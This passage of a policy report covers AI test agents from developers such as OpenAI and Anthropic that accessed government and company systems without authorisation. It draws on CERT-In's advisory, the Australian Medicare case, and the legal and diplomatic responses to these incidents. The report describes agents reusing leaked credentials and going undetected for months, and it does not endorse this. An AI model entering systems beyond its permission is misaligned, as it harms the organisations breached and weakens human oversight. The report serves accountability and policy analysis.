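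None of the affected organisations had detected the access, according to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026). Aryan's article says most had not, but Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* quotes the advisory as saying that the organisations "could not detect the unauthorised access on their own". CERT-In did not name the developers.

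The advisory also describes a separate campaign in which criminals used freely available agent tools for profit. The time between first access and final damage fell from days to a few hours. When victims fixed only some of their weaknesses, the attackers returned within days on a larger scale. Mint attributes these repeat attacks to the criminal campaign, not the developers' tests. But agents in the tests also found the same exposed credential again and reused it in separate operations, so a victim that leaves a key in public code can expect either kind of agent to return.

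CERT-In advises organisations to treat a network as compromised until investigators have "forensically cleared" it, and to keep logs for at least 180 days. It tells developers to block all outgoing connections from their test agents except those a task needs, and to do this at the network level instead of relying on instructions to the model.

Logs kept for 180 days would have covered the Medicare access, which Services Australia's staff learnt of after 84 days, but they won't cover everything that developers are now finding. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and on the day of the advisory, an organisation with 180 days of logs had nothing from before 18 April. A ministry with secrets to protect would be wiser to keep logs for a year or more.

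The advisory can't show how many intrusions remain undetected. CERT-In learnt of the test intrusions because developers searched their own records and chose to report what they found. If a victim had noticed one first, it might have reached CERT-In as an ordinary incident report, which may partly explain why no victim in these cases had detected the intrusion. Detection failed less completely in the cases Anthropic disclosed in July. According to Hindustan Times, the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations, two of which had not noticed.

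Even so, the known cases are probably a small part of the total. A developer can find intrusions that victims missed only if it keeps detailed records and pays to search them. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day, and using about 7,000 specialised processors, to review around 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Few smaller developers could afford this. Nobody holds central records for open-weight models, which people run on their own computers. Criminals and intelligence services also have no reason to disclose their intrusions.

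### Hours to break in, months to find out

The FBI says some ARTEX users gained privileged access in under three hours. The Medicare case took longer, according to tabled documents that Information Age obtained for its timeline. The agent got in on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States).

| Event | Australian date | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has documented the access internally | By 12 August | 54 |
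| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |
| The prime minister makes it public | 23 September | 96 |

The FBI and Australian figures show that a report from outside will usually arrive far too late to stop a theft. They aren't directly comparable, because the FBI's measures the time a quick break-in takes and the Australian ones measure the time taken for discovery and notification. Only automatic limits can act in time, such as a rule that suspends an account when it opens documents much faster than a person could. Such a rule will sometimes lock out an aide who is preparing for a summit, so the ministry needs someone on call to restore access.

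Prompt reporting still matters because other attackers can use the same flaw. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between someone detecting a vulnerability and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if the 10-hour figure is only roughly right, OpenAI's description of an open flaw sat unread for more than three times that long, at an address for tip-offs from the public. A ministry can avoid some of this delay by publishing a contact that staff watch at all hours, and a developer can also call the national cybersecurity agency.

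### Australia's inquiry and planned law

Australia's parliament set up a bipartisan committee on AI in August, before the Medicare access became public. At the committee's hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had confirmed its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

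LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies told the committee they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that the decision was currently theirs. Kwon said a law could provide the standard his company had struggled to develop. The lack of a standard is a plausible reason for delay, but welcoming a duty in principle doesn't commit a company to a short deadline.

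On 12 October, the committee advised the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November, his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review by its own officials. The recommendation on reporting only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). But Albanese said reporting would be mandatory and a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

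None of this was binding by early December. The government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027. The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations and calls for clear reporting deadlines, but it does not change the law either, as the law firm Piper Alderman explains in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

The planned law needs a threshold for reporting. Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare incident as "low", so a duty to report only serious harm might not have covered the incident that prompted the law. A duty to report all misaligned behaviour might overwhelm the regulator with minor cases, such as agents trying a wrong link. Unauthorised access to someone else's system would be a more workable threshold, regardless of what the agent read there.

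The committee also recommends that regulators not use information from compulsory reports to impose penalties, although they could still investigate independently. Companies would then have less to lose by reporting early and fully. But most of the evidence of carelessness is in a company's own records, so regulators may find it hard to build a case independently.

The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. HeadTopics also says the agent broke no current law, but the lack of a complaint doesn't establish this, and the government has not published the review's findings.

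### Binding and voluntary reporting elsewhere

Investigators in the United States have made less public, and officials have not fully explained the breaches at the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour. When LBC reported on the Australian hearing in October, the country had no general requirement for such disclosure.

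Narrower reporting duties did exist. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Both laws define these incidents largely by grave harm or catastrophic risk, so an intrusion in which an agent only read a few files on a statistics portal might not have to be reported.

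In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has a section on mandatory incident reporting. The committee identified ten weaknesses, including the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Mandatory reporting of near misses would cover failed attempts, such as the one on the American Education Department's site.

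India's binding duties fall mainly on the organisations that suffer an intrusion. CERT-In's directions of April 2022 require them to report listed incidents within six hours of noticing them, so the deadline never starts if the victim does not notice the intrusion. The directions also require them to keep logs for 180 days, and Mondaq's *CERT-In Issues Advisory For All Industries To Safeguard Business Operations* notes that they should submit those logs with the report.

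| Place | Binding by December 2026 | Voluntary or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| India | Organisations report listed incidents and keep logs | Developers' disclosures of intrusions during tests |
| Australia | No AI-specific duty on developers | Mandatory reporting and a regulator, with legislation due in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | No AI-specific duty on developers | A parliamentary committee's call for a bill |
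| United States | No general federal duty; California covers critical safety incidents | A federal bill, and companies' own notifications |
| European Union | Providers of the most capable models report serious incidents | A code of practice with suggested deadlines |

### When a state is responsible

A foreign company's test agent, a criminal's agent and an intelligence service's agent may all enter a ministry's systems with the same stolen password and run on computers rented from the same cloud provider. The ministry has to close the security hole in each case, but its government's rights against the country the agent came from depend heavily on who ran the agent.

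The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law, which binds all states, although the articles are not a treaty. Under them, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. If an intelligence service's AI agent oversteps, the lack of an order to intrude would therefore be a weak excuse, although the rule was written with human officials in mind and no court has applied it to an AI agent. A state is responsible for a private company's conduct if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its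 own, but not just because the company has its headquarters there.

The International Court of Justice has interpreted "control" narrowly. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, it found that the United States was not responsible for all the acts of the Contra rebels just because it had funded, trained and equipped them. Responsibility would have required effective control of the operations in question. By this standard, a government that funds a hacking group or buys from an AI company is not automatically responsible for what the group's or company's agents do. On the public evidence, OpenAI's access to the Medicare portal was not an act of the United States.

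International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, and governments disagree about whether merely entering another state's computers violates its sovereignty. An intrusion that disables a hospital or a power station is much easier to classify as unlawful.

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Governments dispute how far this rule binds them in cyberspace. UN members endorsed a similar norm for cyberspace in 2015, but it is voluntary. The word "knowingly" matters for test agents because Washington could not have knowingly tolerated an intrusion that OpenAI hadn't found. If a reporting law had brought the case to officials in August, they would have had much less excuse for not telling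 Australia.

International law sets no single standard of proof for attributing an intrusion to a state. The victim state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the responsible state meet its obligations. They must be proportionate, and the victim must normally call on the other state to comply first. If the victim blames the wrong state, its countermeasures are unlawful. Force in self-defence requires an armed attack, and copying files does not amount to one.

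### How an accident could escalate

Suppose an American company's test agent uses a leaked password to enter a Chinese ministry's network. The ministry's staff see an American cloud address, a stolen credential and movement between servers. Beijing asks Washington for an explanation. American officials check their own agencies and truthfully deny responsibility. Weeks later the company discovers and reports the intrusion, which makes the earlier denial look like a lie.

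In a similar case on a smaller scale, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September without mentioning the Medicare access. Kwon told the inquiry that Altman didn't know about it, although others in the company did. A government that relies on assurances from a company's leaders could therefore give others false assurances in good faith.

In ordinary times, one stray agent is unlikely to cause a military crisis. Governments have found foreign spies in their networks for decades and have usually answered with protests, sanctions, expulsions or spying of their own. The danger is greater during a confrontation, such as one over Taiwan, and when the agent reaches a power grid or a military command system. Defenders of such systems may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack, and waiting for proof could seem reckless to them. There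 is no publicly known case of an AI agent setting off such a crisis.

A government could also mistake deliberate spying for an accident. A state could give its spying agent a harmless-looking research question, then claim the intrusion was accidental if the agent is caught. Governments that learn to expect stray test agents may accept this explanation too readily.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Officials revived the idea of a channel in May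 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

In September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term. China's State Council used the word "AI" to describe the same agreement, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Progress looked modest when Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, but its scope and operation were still unclear. By early December, there was no public report that either side had used the channel, and no published document obliges them to use it.

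Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Keeping humans involved could slow a rash response to a misread intrusion, but it wouldn't help them identify who was behind the agent.

The specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Only Triolo's threshold would have covered the Medicare access. This lower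 threshold seems better suited to preventing misunderstandings, because an intrusion that has done no damage yet can still look like preparation for an attack. But it would also produce many more warnings, each revealing a weakness.

Triolo adds that both governments first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without them, an official at the American end may have nothing to pass on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

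Even with a working channel, each government would need a reason to believe the other's messages. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called a hotline a step in the right direction but thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A warning would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim complained and included details the victim could check in its own logs, such as times, addresses and the accounts used. It would be more convincing still if the activity then stopped. But confirming the details might require the victim to reveal what its monitoring can detect, and neither government will readily reveal that to a rival.
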